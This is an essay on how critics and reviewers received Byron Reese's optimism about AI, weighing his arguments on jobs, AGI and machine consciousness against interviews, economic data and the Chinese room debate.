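# Criticism and reception of Byron Reese's optimism about AI

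## Reese's claims and how reviewers received the books

Byron Reese is an American technology entrepreneur, author and speaker based in Austin, Texas. He has founded several internet companies and once created a website that carried only good news. In 2013 he was chief innovation officer of Demand Media, a company that produced web articles in bulk. He later became chief executive of Gigaom, a technology research company, and hosted its podcast Voices in AI, where he interviewed people who build or study artificial intelligence.

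Reese makes three claims about AI that other people have disputed. First, he argues that AI and robots will not cause lasting mass unemployment, because people will find new work as machines take over the old. Second, he argues that nobody knows whether engineers can build a conscious machine or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. He thinks anyone who feels sure of the answer is relying on a belief about what people are. Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as feeling heat rather than only registering it as a thermometer does. Third, he expects technology, including AI, to leave people much better off on the whole.

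### The four books

Reese's optimism is older than his interest in AI. In *Infinite Progress* (2013), he predicted that the internet and technology would end ignorance, disease, poverty, hunger and war. He told del Valle in an email, reported in *Innovation officer optimistic about role of technology, Internet in our future* (2013), that he wrote the book to defend the optimistic viewpoint and expected optimists to read it more readily than pessimists would. The book's chapter on poverty already outlines his later view of automation, in which machines do the labor that needs no human ability and people get abundance and leisure.

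Almost everything critics have written about Reese and AI concerns *The Fourth Age* (2018), his book on the subject. His next two books range more widely. BenBella Books' page for *Stories, Dice, and Rocks that Think* (2022) describes a history in three acts: language let people imagine the future, probability theory let them calculate it, and computers now let them predict it beyond the limits of their own brains. In *We Are Agora* (2023), Reese proposes that humanity is literally one living creature, a superorganism made of people as a hive is made of bees. BenBella's page for that book lists long-term progress among the things this idea might explain, and the biography there says Reese strongly believes that technology will help bring about a new golden age.

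### The plan of The Fourth Age

In *The Fourth Age*, Reese starts from the thesis that very little has changed in five thousand years. People in antiquity had weddings, gossip, cosmetics and celebrity endorsements, and archaeologists have found lead sling bullets with the word "catch" on them, a joke we still understand. Reese argues that technology has transformed humanity only three times. Fire, 100,000 years ago, led to language; agriculture, 10,000 years ago, led to cities and warfare; and the wheel and writing, 5,000 years ago, led to the nation state. To count, a group of related technologies has to change people permanently, even in their bodies. Reese considers AI and robotics the fourth such group.

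Reese thinks people disagree about AI mainly because they disagree about three older philosophical questions, and he asks readers to answer all three before reading on. Gigaom published the relevant chapters as excerpts in spring 2018.

Reese (2018), in *The Big Questions*, offers two answers to what the universe is made of. Materialism, which he also calls monism, is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Dualism is the view that something else exists too. That could be souls, but a dualist need not be religious and may hold only that hopes, regrets and experiences are not physical, even if events in the brain trigger them. To present the case for dualism, Reese uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which Mary knows every physical fact about color but has spent her life in a gray room. The question is whether she learns anything when she walks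 out and sees color. Reese also gives the traditional objection to dualism: if wanting a sandwich is not physical, how does it get your body to stand up and make one?

Reese asks whether we are machines, animals or humans. If we are machines, an atom-by-atom copy of a person would go to the office and do that person's job. If we are animals, life has some quality that machines lack, and the question for AI is whether a computer could be alive. If we are humans, in his special sense of the word, something further, such as consciousness or a soul, sets us apart from both machines and animals.

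Reese gives three possibilities for what the "self" is, the "I" that a person means in saying "I understand". It could be a trick of the brain, in the sense of a clever solution rather than a deception. The brain combines its senses into one experience and lets one process at a time "have the floor", with nobody in charge. The self could also be an emergent mind, which arises from brain cells much as an ant colony's behavior arises from ants that know nothing of it. The third possibility is that it is a soul.

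For Reese, the answers should determine what a reader expects of AI. If people are physical machines and the self is a trick of the brain, then nature has already built a thinking machine and there is reason to expect that engineers could build another, but a reader who believes the self is a soul has no such reason for confidence. Reese even compares the hopeful engineers to Pacific islanders who built bamboo runways after the Second World War and waited for cargo planes to land.

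### Friendly notices

Most reviewers liked *The Fourth Age*, largely because it makes the questions behind the AI debate accessible to people with no technical background. The New York Times, in a short notice reprinted by the Minneapolis Star Tribune, called the book "entertaining and engaging" and good at making readers face hard questions without pretending that experts agree on the answers. In *What the Brave New World Will Mean*, a review in the December issue of The Book Review India, Bhargava (2019) found it very funny and "meant for everyone". She thought its purpose was to help readers work out their own beliefs so that they can understand what technologists claim. Booklist, the American Library Association's review magazine, called it "timely, highly informative, and certainly optimistic", a line the publisher still uses.

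Cocking reviewed the book for Irish Tech News in *The Fourth Age, Smart Robots, Conscious Computers, and the Future of Humanity*, which embeds posts from August 2019. The review recommended the book as a "considered and balanced appraisal" that falls between the positions of Ray Kurzweil, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. In May 2018 the reviewer for Popular Electronics went further and endorsed Reese's conclusions, calling the outlook "appropriately optimistic (and decidedly not techno-utopian)". getAbstract's summary of *The Fourth Age* includes an editorial rating of 8, and Founders Space's *The Fourth Age by Byron Reese* consists of a few sentences and a four-star rating.

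These are short pieces, and some of the praise is less independent than it looks. The publisher promises that the book will show "how—rather than what—we should think" about AI. John Mackey, co-founder of the grocery chain Whole Foods, draws the same contrast in his endorsement, and Cocking's review opens by reproducing the publisher's description nearly word for word. The publisher lists endorsements from Mackey and Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, under the same heading as the Times and Booklist, but both were printed to sell the book and should not count as reviews. The Italian site Startupbusiness also reviewed the book in 2018. In its later article on the 2022 and 2023 books, *We Are Agora, Byron Reese explores the micro and macro of life*, the writer discloses having written the preface to the Italian edition of *The Fourth Age*, and so is not a neutral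 judge of that book.

### Complaints about history and evidence

In a favorable review of *The Fourth Age* (2018) in the September 2018 issue of Manhattan Book Review, the reviewer's one reservation is that Reese sometimes oversimplifies history and its relationship to technology. The reviewer gives no example, but there is one in the book's opening pages. Reese lists antibiotics and the elimination of smallpox among the achievements of the last century or so, and a paragraph later says that humanity hasn't really changed, because we still have weddings, tattoos and gossip. His claim holds only if you pick the things that stayed the same and leave out changes such as parents no longer expecting to bury a child. This selectiveness matters beyond the introduction because a history with exactly three earlier turning points makes it much easier to treat AI as the next in a series whose direction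 we already know.

Franz Dill, a technologist who had worked in the field for decades, reviewed the book on his blog, Eponymous Pickle, on 26 July 2018. In *The Fourth Age by Byron Reese* (2018), he liked the four-age structure and recommended the book for "your non-technical manager", but found "no details and no references" and thought Reese was sometimes too glib. For more depth, he recommended *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is far more worried about AI than Reese.

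Ordinary readers were kinder on average. The Goodreads page for *La quarta era* has mostly English reviews despite its Italian title. About three quarters of its roughly 1,050 ratings are four or five stars, and about 6% are one or two. The few harsh reviews repeat Dill's point more angrily. One reader in December 2018 lowered their rating because the book had no bibliography, and asked how an author could refer to so much of other people's work without crediting it. Another, in August 2021, gave up 69% of the way through, complaining that the book had run out of facts and turned to speculation.

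Reviewers of the later books complained more about structure. Irish Tech News' *Stories, Dice & Rocks That Think, reviewed* compares roughly the first 150 pages to "interesting after dinner anecdotes" lacking a narrative, though the reviewer found the rest insightful. A reader on Goodreads' page for *Stories, Dice, and Rocks That Think* thought its three sections "clumsily linked". *We Are Agora* has received very little published criticism. Michael Shermer, the founder of Skeptic magazine, interviewed Reese to introduce the book rather than review it, and Skeptic's *Does Humanity Function as a Single Superorganism?* lists machine consciousness among the topics.

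### The one long attack

Only one reviewer seems to have criticized Reese at length, and that review was of his 2013 book, *Infinite Progress*, which came out before he had written much about AI. In *Silicon Gospel* (Los Angeles Review of Books, 2013), the reviewer treats the book as an example of Silicon Valley ideology and calls Reese's history a set of "cherry-picked and underdeveloped vignettes". The book has no bibliography, and Reese quotes two paragraphs of statistics from Wikipedia, saying that he verified the numbers. The reviewer looked up the page and found it full of "citation needed" tags.

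Much of the review is mockery, but the reviewer also makes a two-part argument. Reese concedes that technology can solve only technical problems, but according to the reviewer, he then redescribes nearly every problem as technical. The clearest case is ignorance, which Reese would cure with the "Digital Echo", a lifelong record of what each person does. Machines would pool these records and search them for advice on how to live. The reviewer points out that people in this scheme wouldn't learn to think or judge, but would hand those abilities over to a recommendation engine. The reviewer also argues that Reese writes as if the technology were inevitable, which leaves little room for questions about who runs it and for whose benefit.

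On ignorance this seems right to me-too readers of the scheme and hard to answer, but on hunger the reviewer overreaches.

He accuses Reese of treating hunger as a shortage of technology, but in the passages he quotes, Reese says that people starve because they lack money and that we could end hunger if we wanted to badly enough. The New York Journal of Books review of *Infinite Progress* quotes Reese's openly political conclusion that hunger will end when access to food is a human right and leading nations tie their friendship to that principle.

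That second review is much friendlier, but its author still says that Reese writes "as an evangelist" and is selective with facts. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, enjoyed the book but pointed out on his blog, AndyHinesight, that Reese describes a single future and never says when it will arrive. The end of poverty is plausible if there is no deadline, but a forecast with no date can't be wrong, and Hines suspected that Reese was describing the future he would like to see. Hines also counted how much space Reese gives to problems, and found one paragraph on resources and three pages on what could go wrong.

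No long critical review of *The Fourth Age* has turned up, and neither Kirkus Reviews nor Publishers Weekly, two American trade magazines that review many new books, appears to have covered it. The book's friendly reception is weak evidence that its arguments are good, because hardly anyone who reviewed it tested them.

### Is the book neutral?

Reviewers understood Reese's message very differently. Booklist found the book "certainly optimistic", while the Times reviewer wrote that Reese "makes the possibility of impending doom quite palpable". One Goodreads reader praised him in May 2019 for keeping his opinions out of it, and another complained in November that year that he was too optimistic. This is probably because Reese argues for each position in turn, and someone writing a 200-word review remembers whichever was most vivid.

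The most partisan reading came from AI and Faith, an organization that wants religious communities to have a larger part in AI ethics. In its review of *The Fourth Age*, it concluded that the case for or against AGI is "about beliefs", and that materialism is as much a matter of faith as any other view. In a second article, it used the book to argue that materialists dominate and distort the discussion of AI and are "bad at ethics". As evidence, it cited a passage in which Reese lists three reasons why materialism unsettles people, the last being that killing a person seems to matter no more than smashing a boulder. Both articles omit Reese's statement, directly after the list, that there are plausible answers to all three.

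Still, Reese made this reading easy. He attaches three disturbing consequences to materialism but only one technical objection to dualism. He tells readers that they are dualists if they think Mary learned anything when she left her gray room, although many materialists think she did learn something, such as how to recognize and imagine red. Jackson later gave up the anti-materialist conclusion. Reese also tells readers who are neither materialists nor dualists to count themselves as dualists, which includes the undecided and people who think that everything is mental. These choices make the non-materialist camp look larger and more comfortable than it is.

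Reese doesn't attempt neutrality about work and the future. In a passage that one Goodreads reader copied out, he says he believes "firmly" that much of the workforce needs to be liberated from work a machine can do. Metcalfe's endorsement praises Reese for letting readers make their own choices, then adds that he "reveals himself to be an optimist". An author is entitled to a view, but the praise for teaching people how to think fits the philosophical chapters better than the rest.

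None of these reviewers mention that sorting opinions by their assumptions also makes every disagreement about AI look metaphysical, when many are not. Someone who believes in souls can watch a machine pass an exam and conclude that it can pass exams, and a materialist can think that AGI is a century off for engineering reasons. The three questions matter most to whether a machine feels anything, but Reese tends to ask about that and about its abilities together.

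*Correction to one garbled sentence above, in "The one long attack": it should read "On ignorance this objection is hard to answer, but on hunger the reviewer overreaches."*

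## Will AI reduce the number of jobs?

Reese bases his argument about jobs on economic history, and readers can follow most of it without deciding what the self is. In several interviews, he said almost word for word that technology has always destroyed jobs, about half of them every 40 to 50 years, yet the West has had full employment and rising wages for 250 years. He argues that when a new tool makes people more productive, they use it to do more, and the extra activity creates new jobs that are usually better than the old ones. He sees AI as another such tool and expects the same result.

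Reese's optimism about jobs could mean three things. The first is that at least as many jobs will appear as disappear. The second is that the mix of jobs will change, which hardly anyone disputes. The third is that nobody will be worse off for long, which is a much stronger claim, because the total number of jobs can hold steady while a 55-year-old secretary never earns as much again. Reese's evidence is mostly about the total, but he presents the conclusion as good news for everybody.

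In Seedcamp's *Byron Reese on Conscious Computers and the Future of Humanity* (2018), an interview on an investment firm's podcast, Reese responds to the common complaint that a fast-food order taker can't become a geneticist. He agrees, but says the order taker doesn't have to, because a chain of promotions can fill the job. A college professor becomes the geneticist, a high school biology teacher gets the professor's job, a substitute teacher gets the high school job, and so on down the line. On this view, the only question is whether everybody can do a job slightly harder than the one they have now.

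### The 47% figure

Anyone making this case in 2018 had to address a famous 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Reese told Tonya Hall of ZDNet, in *Robots will not take over most jobs* (2019), that the press had misreported it. He said the study actually found that machines could do 47% of the things people do in their jobs, which he considered unsurprising.

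Reese is right that Frey and Osborne declined to predict how many jobs would be lost, but wrong to treat their 47% as a share of tasks. It is the share of employment in occupations they judged highly automatable. A later OECD study, which Reese also cites, supports his case much better. It looked at tasks within jobs and found only about 9% of jobs at high risk.

Reese's own survey is weaker evidence. He put a ten-question test on his website that asks, for instance, whether a job requires emotional connection or managing people, and he says thousands of responses show that very few jobs are at risk. But the test scores jobs on abilities he already thought machines lacked, so the results mostly reflect his own opinion.

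### How fast is too fast?

Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China who now runs the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures, gave Reese the fullest reply he received in person, in *Episode 74* of Voices in AI. Lee agreed that technology creates enough jobs in the long run, but he expected AI to displace 20 to 45% of jobs within 15 years, too quickly for new jobs to appear or for people to retrain.

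Neither of them worked out how far apart they were. If a share *s* of today's jobs disappears over *n* years at a steady rate, the yearly loss is 1 − (1 − *s*)^(1/*n*).

| Scenario | Jobs lost | Period | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reese's normal turnover, slower figure | 50% | 50 years | 1.4% |
| Reese's normal turnover, faster figure | 50% | 40 years | 1.7% |
| Lee, low end | 20% | 15 years | 1.5% |
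| Lee, high end | 45% | 15 years | 3.9% |
| Half of all jobs in a decade | 50% | 10 years | 6.7% |

The low end of Lee's range is about what Reese considers normal, and only the high end would be unusual. But Lee didn't specify whether he was counting AI's losses on top of the usual turnover. If he was, even the low end would be unusual. The comparison is also rough because Reese doesn't explain how he arrived at his figure of 40 to 50 years.

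In *The Fourth Age*, Reese (2018) calls the worry about speed an old one and points out that the economist John Maynard Keynes voiced it in 1930. He went further with Lee, saying that speed has never mattered. He said that the United States went from getting 5% of its power from steam to 95% in 22 years, which made millions of draft animals obsolete, and that industry switched from steam to electricity in maybe seven years. He said neither change produced even a blip in unemployment.

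The dates in this otherwise strong reply are wrong. America had more horses and mules around 1915 than ever before, long after steam arrived. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the power in American factories in 1900 and took until about 1920 to pass half. Because these changes were slow, the missing blip is weak evidence of what a fast change would do.

Reese also overstates the stability of American unemployment, which he puts between 5 and 10% for 250 years, apart from the Depression. Nobody measured the rate regularly before the 1940s, and economists' estimates for the 1890s stay above 10% for several years. Still, unemployment did not keep rising as machines spread, which is all his argument requires.

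Reese has some support from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who told him in *Episode 60* of Voices in AI that automation displaces jobs at a steady overall rate. Machines become cheap enough to replace people at very different times in different occupations. Hanson thought that even replacing every truck driver within 20 years would fit the pattern of the past century. But he also thought that human-level software was probably centuries away, and that the next event would most likely be another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and investment. The winter didn't come, and AI has advanced much faster than Hanson assumed, so his reassurance is weaker now than when he gave it.

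### Does higher productivity create enough work?

Reese's favorite example is the cash machine. It did much of a bank teller's job, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and hired more tellers. Lee answered that such effects last only while the technology is imperfect, and guessed that tellers would be mostly gone in ten years. The number of American tellers had already been falling for about a decade when they spoke.

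The arithmetic supports Lee, at least within a single occupation. If machines take over half of the work behind a service, people have to buy twice as much of it to keep the same number of workers busy, and five times as much if machines take over 80%. A boom early in automation therefore doesn't show that demand will keep up later.

Reese has a better reply for the economy as a whole, where new jobs can appear in other industries. In 1993 a far-sighted person could have predicted that the internet would hurt travel agents and newspapers, but not that it would produce eBay or Airbnb. Lee said that his firm was investing in products aimed at about 150 million jobs worldwide, including those of cashiers, fruit pickers and telemarketers, and that he couldn't name the 150 million that would replace them. Reese rightly thought this was to be expected, so our failure to imagine future jobs is poor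 evidence that there won't be any.

Reese suggested that if AI destroys jobs faster, it should create them faster too, but he offered little reason for this beyond more opportunities and more entrepreneurs. As Lee pointed out, a company can get AI through the cloud without building any infrastructure. But new industries still have to find customers, raise money and train people, and it isn't obvious that these steps would speed up as much as job losses.

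### Moving up one notch

Lee rejected the chain of promotions, calling it a "utopian escalation". He said AI would hit the least educated people, who were the worst placed to start moving up. Reese replied that higher productivity always raises wages. Lee answered that this might work over 30, 40 or 50 years, but AI was coming in 10 or 15. The two also disagreed about inequality. Reese wanted to ask only whether the poorest fifth were better off than before. Lee agreed that they were, but thought that people also compare themselves with others.

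The chain is a sensible account of how labor markets can adjust, but it requires every vacancy to open soon and near someone who can fill it. A new genetics laboratory in Boston doesn't help a town in Ohio whose call center has closed. "Always" is also too strong for wages. In Britain, ordinary wages barely changed in the first four decades of the nineteenth century, although output per worker kept rising. Someone who started work in 1800 could have been employed for a whole career without seeing the gains that Reese promises.

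### Machines that can do the new jobs too

The arguments so far assume that people will be better than machines at the new jobs. Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, doubts this. KQED's *Futurist Martin Ford on the Threat of a Jobless Future* (2017) summarizes his view that "good jobs" in law, healthcare and software design will disappear as well. CustomerThink reports that he expects this transition to differ from earlier ones because machines can now, in a limited sense, think. Ford discussed jobs with Reese on Voices in AI, but this is his general case, not a reply to Reese. Applied to Reese's argument, it means that a machine able to learn the old job may learn the new one before the displaced worker does. Reese's own example of steam raises a similar problem, because the draft animals it replaced did not move into new jobs.

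Hanson considers an extreme case of this with "ems", software copies of particular human brains. Once ems are cheap, he told Reese, people will lose the ability to earn money by working. Humans would start out owning all the capital, and since the economy might double every month instead of every 15 years, anyone with a share of it could retire rich. People who own only their ability to work would have nothing to sell. On The Jim Rutt Show, another podcast, Hanson said wages would fall to near subsistence because factories could make ems as fast as anyone wanted them, greatly increasing the number of workers.

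Reese didn't dispute any of the economics. He asked Hanson whether people are machines, and how anyone could be sure of copying a brain we don't understand. Those are fair questions, but they make his optimism about jobs depend on his doubts about AGI. His history of steam and electricity no longer supports that optimism if engineers can build machines that do everything people do.

In Voices in AI's *Episode 6* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom answered Reese's question about jobs with "The goal is full unemployment," meaning that machines should do everything so that people don't have to. He said people would then need an income from capital or redistribution, which he thought feasible in a much richer economy, and would need to find meaning outside work, as British aristocrats once did. Reese moved on to his closing question without replying. Their views are closer than they seem, since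 Reese thinks it dehumanizing to make a person do a job that a machine could do, though Bostrom expects machines to be able to do every job eventually.

### The job market in 2026

Reese's forecast for net employment has held up so far, with no mass unemployment in 2026. In September, The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* put the US unemployment rate at 4.1%, lower than in almost 90% of months over the past half-century, and employers had added 162,000 jobs in August.

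The Economist goes further and estimates that AI has created around one million American jobs, against roughly 200,000 layoffs attributed to AI since mid-2023. Its journalists found about 320,000 more jobs in five industries behind the data-center boom than broader trends would suggest, and a similar comparison gave about 730,000 extra jobs for engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists. They concede that AI didn't create every one of these. In preliminary research that the article cites, Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, searched career histories for jobs that wouldn't exist without AI and also arrived at about a million, all of them professional jobs. But many of the data-center jobs depend on a building boom. Goldman Sachs calculates that annual spending on AI equipment and power is roughly $500 billion above its 2022 level, and some of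 the construction work will end if that spending falls.

Burgess (2026), in *Young people should be optimistic about AI*, subtracts the Economist's figure for jobs lost from its figure for jobs gained and reports a net gain of 800,000 jobs. This is wrong because the two figures measure different things.

The gains include all employment above trend, while the losses include only layoffs that companies blamed on AI. The losses therefore omit jobs that disappear when a firm doesn't replace a departing clerk, and SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that personnel executives see AI's effect more in avoided hiring and merged roles than in layoffs. The Economist itself reports that since January 2023 employment has fallen by about 10% among customer-service workers and 15% among secretaries and administrative assistants. Millions of Americans do these jobs, so the declines total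 several hundred thousand jobs, more than all the layoffs blamed on AI. Secretarial work was shrinking long before chatbots, and the net effect of AI may well be positive, but nobody knows whether it is 800,000 jobs.

The layoff count also looks incomplete when compared with Reese's own figure. Companies announced about 16,000 AI-related cuts a month in 2026. That is roughly 0.1% of American jobs a year, less than a tenth of the 1.4% that he considers normal. Either AI has displaced very few people so far, or most displacement goes unannounced.

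The mix of jobs is clearly changing, though not always as people predicted. Lee was right about customer service, but he also gave paralegals as an example of an occupation that AI would shrink. The number of paralegals rose by about 11% between 2023 and 2025, while overall employment rose by about 2.5%.

The claim that nobody loses for long is hardest to defend for young workers. Unemployment among new American graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points, and SIEPR calls theirs the most challenging job market in years. SIEPR thinks AI may be partly responsible, because some evidence suggests it is reducing demand for young white-collar workers, but doesn't say how much of the rise AI explains.

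The Economist, however, found the gap between unemployment among 20- to 24-year-olds and the overall rate close to a multi-decade low. The two findings can both be true, because many people of that age have no degree. Also, a graduate who would have become a junior programmer but now works in a shop still counts as employed, despite having moved down a notch instead of up. Neither figure shows how often that happens or how long it lasts. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and compare their earnings.

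Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, defends a more careful version of Reese's optimism, though he wasn't discussing Reese. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He also says that future jobs will be radically different and that people will need to adapt a great deal, starting with AI researchers and software engineers. He advises them to start now by building skills that complement AI. Reese trusts that everybody will move up a notch, whereas Narayanan treats the outcome as dependent on what people do. He also limits his framework to a world without a discontinuity such as AI that improves itself.

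The economist Anton Korinek argues in a talk, *The economics of transformative AI*, that no economic law makes technology create jobs. He says it did so in the past because human labor was the bottleneck. He expects wages to rise with automation up to some threshold and then collapse suddenly. Before that threshold, Korinek and Reese would predict much the same job market. Employers in 2026 still need people for a great deal of work, so that year's low unemployment gives little reason to prefer one of their views to the other.

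## Does general intelligence need consciousness?

Reese's forecast about jobs is most likely to hold if engineers never build AGI, and he doubts they will. His main reason is that we don't understand ourselves. He told Seedcamp's *This Much I Know* (2018) that nobody can explain how the brain works, how it produces a mind or why we are conscious, so he is unconvinced that anyone can build something similar.

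That list combines intelligence, consciousness and understanding, which can exist separately. Intelligence is the ability to do well at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, and you can test it by setting tasks. Consciousness is subjective experience, for which nobody has an agreed test. People use "understanding" to mean either knowing how things relate well enough to answer new questions, which shows in what you do, or the experience of getting the point, which needn't show at all. Much of Reese's case depends on moving from one of these meanings to the other.

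### The bamboo runway

Reese tells a story about islanders in Melanesia who had seen planes bring goods to the American forces. They built bamboo runways and copied everything else the Americans did, even making radios from coconuts and drilling with wooden guns, but no planes came. Reese asks whether people who hope to build a conscious computer are making the same mistake by copying the outward form of a mind and expecting it to become conscious.

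This worry is fair about consciousness but weak about intelligence. The islanders' bamboo runways brought in no aircraft, whereas AI researchers built programs that played chess, then programs that translated, then programs that wrote other programs. That progress makes it sensible to keep extending the work on intelligence. With consciousness, we might not even be able to tell whether we had succeeded.

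Reese argues that confidence in AGI rests on the belief that people are machines, and his evidence comes from his own podcast. In December 2023 he told the futurist Ross Dawson, in *Byron Reese on the human superorganism, collective intelligence, saving humanity*, that he had asked all 118 guests whether general intelligence was possible, and all but three had said yes. He said that when he asked those who said yes whether people are machines, they all said of course.

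Nearly everyone gave both answers, so the survey can't show that one belief produced the other. Some guests may have expected AGI because of what programs could already do. Materialism doesn't necessarily lead to a belief in AGI, either. The philosopher John Searle, whose best-known argument Reese uses, thought the brain is a biological machine but denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind.

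### How far does Reese deny it?

*The Fourth Age* leaves the question open. Reese told Seedcamp that the book never tells readers what he thinks about these issues, and the parts on AGI are consistent with that. The extract *The Case For and Against AGI* (Reese, 2018) asks whether AGI is even possible. Despite its title, Reese's essay *The Case Against a General AI in 2019* also argues both sides. On one side, computers are "as dead as fried chicken"; on the other, they have repeatedly done things that people said they never would. Quoting either passage as his own conclusion would be a mistake.

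He was less reticent in interviews. He told Seedcamp that he used to be much more inclined to expect AGI, but writing the book had changed his mind. In 2018 he saw no evidence for it, though he wouldn't say he disbelieved it.

Reese also hinted at why he treats mind and ability together. He said that if there is something in people beyond physics and chemistry, it must be "wrapped up in our intelligence". His example was a driver who drifts off and then realizes that three miles have gone by. The driver handled the traffic intelligently while hardly conscious, but didn't write a poem or do anything else creative. Reese suggested that this might be as far as a machine can go. This is one of his better ideas, because it gives consciousness a function and implies that machines without it should fail at creative work.

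### What Bostrom told him

Reese had heard the main objections about half a year before the book came out, when he interviewed Nick Bostrom for Gigaom's *Voices in AI* (2017). Bostrom said that human-level AI would come eventually. Reese answered that his smartphone showed no sign of heading toward sapience, and that we can't explain the only human-level intelligence we know of. He asked how anyone could conclude from this that AGI was all but inevitable.

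Bostrom replied that the brain proves such a system can exist. It is a finite, three-pound biological object, and we have no reason to think its intelligence is near the maximum possible. Engineers could work out its architecture and learning methods and run them on a computer, or they might build such a system sooner with a purely synthetic design.

Reese's ignorance argument is a much bigger problem for the first route than for the second. People bred dogs for thousands of years before anybody knew about genes. But Bostrom's proof does assume that whatever makes the brain intelligent is physical, so Reese is right about hidden assumptions here.

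His favorite evidence has the same limitation. In 2018 he repeatedly cited OpenWorm, a project to reproduce a tiny worm's behavior by simulating its 302 neurons. He said people had been trying for 20 years and didn't know whether it was possible, but the project began in 2011. Its difficulties do suggest that copying a brain is very hard, but they aren't much evidence about systems that don't copy one.

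Reese then asked where consciousness comes from, and Bostrom said, "The brain." Pressed for a mechanism, Bostrom guessed that running a certain type of computation produces experience, whether the hardware is silicon or carbon, a view called computationalism. He immediately added his main objection to Reese's approach, which doesn't depend on that guess. He argued that we can usually judge a machine's intellectual performance without deciding whether it is conscious, and that an intelligent machine that felt nothing could still have enormous effects on the world.

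### The Chinese room

Reese responded with Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room full of special books. Someone slides a question in Chinese under the door. The man looks up the first character, which leads him to the second, and so on until a book tells him what to copy out. The Chinese speaker outside reads a brilliant answer, but the man has no idea what it is about. Reese said that a computer works the same way, and that its lack of understanding is "a really concrete limit to what it is able to do".

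That last step doesn't follow. The answers in the story are brilliant by assumption, so the room can answer questions, whatever else it lacks. Searle meant to show that correct answers don't prove understanding. If he succeeded, the room is an example of performance without understanding, which is what Bostrom had just asked Reese to consider.

Bostrom replied instead that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of the man, the room and the books together. We don't expect one piece of a computer's memory to understand what the program does, either. Reese knew the traditional answer, in which the man memorizes every book and walks around outside. He is now the entire system, and he still doesn't understand the notes that people hand him.

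Bostrom then questioned whether such a man could exist. A table listing an answer for every possible question wouldn't fit into a brain, or even into the observable universe. He gave no figures, but they are easy to supply. With 3,000 characters to choose from, the number of possible 24-character questions is

3,000^24 ≈ 3 × 10^83,

and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Most of those strings are gibberish, of course. But even if only 30 characters could sensibly come next at each point, there would be more than 10^88 possible passages of 60 characters, which is a couple of sentences.

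Any system that really answers such questions must therefore work some other way. Bostrom suggested that it would have to find the regularities in a subject and build a compact model of them, which would also let it answer questions that nobody had listed in advance. This compression may be part of understanding. If so, a compact system might understand a subject, while an impossible lookup table that gave the same perfect answers might not.

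Reese went on to another topic, but Searle's original version of the room allows a reply. The man in it follows a rulebook, which could describe any program, including a very compact one, and Searle would say that the man still doesn't understand a word. So Bostrom's answer works against Reese's version of the room but not against Searle's.

Language models have since made the argument more concrete. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, stores what it learned in 175 billion numbers. That is far fewer than 10^83, and the model can respond to sentences that nobody has written before, so it can't be working from a complete table. A man who memorized those numbers and did one multiplication a second would need more than 5,000 years to produce each word or piece of a word. It is hard to know what to think about such a man, because our confidence that he understands nothing comes from picturing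 somebody with a phrase book.

This makes "it only follows rules" a weak reason to expect a machine to be bad at something, though it doesn't prove that GPT-3 had any experience of understanding.

### From five to 500 years

Reese told Bostrom that people in the industry expected AGI in anywhere from five to 500 years, and called the range "a pretty telling fact". The range shows that nobody had a reliable way to forecast AGI. It isn't evidence that AGI is impossible, since all of these people expected it to happen, and it is no reason to dismiss the five-year estimates.

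Bostrom responded in terms of probabilities. He and his colleagues had asked leading machine learning researchers by what year they thought there was a 50% chance of AI that can do everything humans can do. The median answer was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group. Bostrom said that these were subjective opinions and that AGI could come much later or sooner. He criticized people who put the chance at practically zero for several centuries, because we have a poor record of predicting what technology can't do over such periods.

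Expert forecasts have changed since then but remain uncertain. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. But when the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The two descriptions mean nearly the same thing, so the 69-year gap supports Reese's suspicion of expert forecasts.

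### Reese's claims meet the machines

In 2018 Reese told Seedcamp that he couldn't find a chatbot able to say whether a nickel or the sun is bigger. He also gave a harder example, in which a doctor takes a phone call at his favorite restaurant, looks worried and runs out without paying. Asked whether the owners should call the police, people see at once that he probably had an emergency and will pay next time. Reese thought it might be literally impossible for a machine to answer such questions, even with enough data and computers, but ordinary chatbots now answer both.

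Reese explained the difficulty in an interview with the trade magazine Design News (Wiltz, 2018, *Who's Afraid of General AI?*). If you imagine a trout in a river and an identical trout in a jar of formaldehyde, you know immediately that they weigh the same and smell different, although you have never compared them. Reese called this transfer learning, "the whole ball of wax", and did not believe that machine learning could produce it, because there were too many permutations. He took this explosion of possibilities as a barrier to machines, whereas Bostrom, who pointed out the same explosion in the Chinese room, took it as a reason why an intelligent system would have to compress.

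Reese also told Wiltz that ingesting everything ever written wouldn't necessarily enable a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, describes an experiment in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is short, and developers train such models on more than raw text, so the qualifier "necessarily" partly protects Reese's claim. But the result is hard to reconcile with his remark that computers can do math very fast "and that's it".

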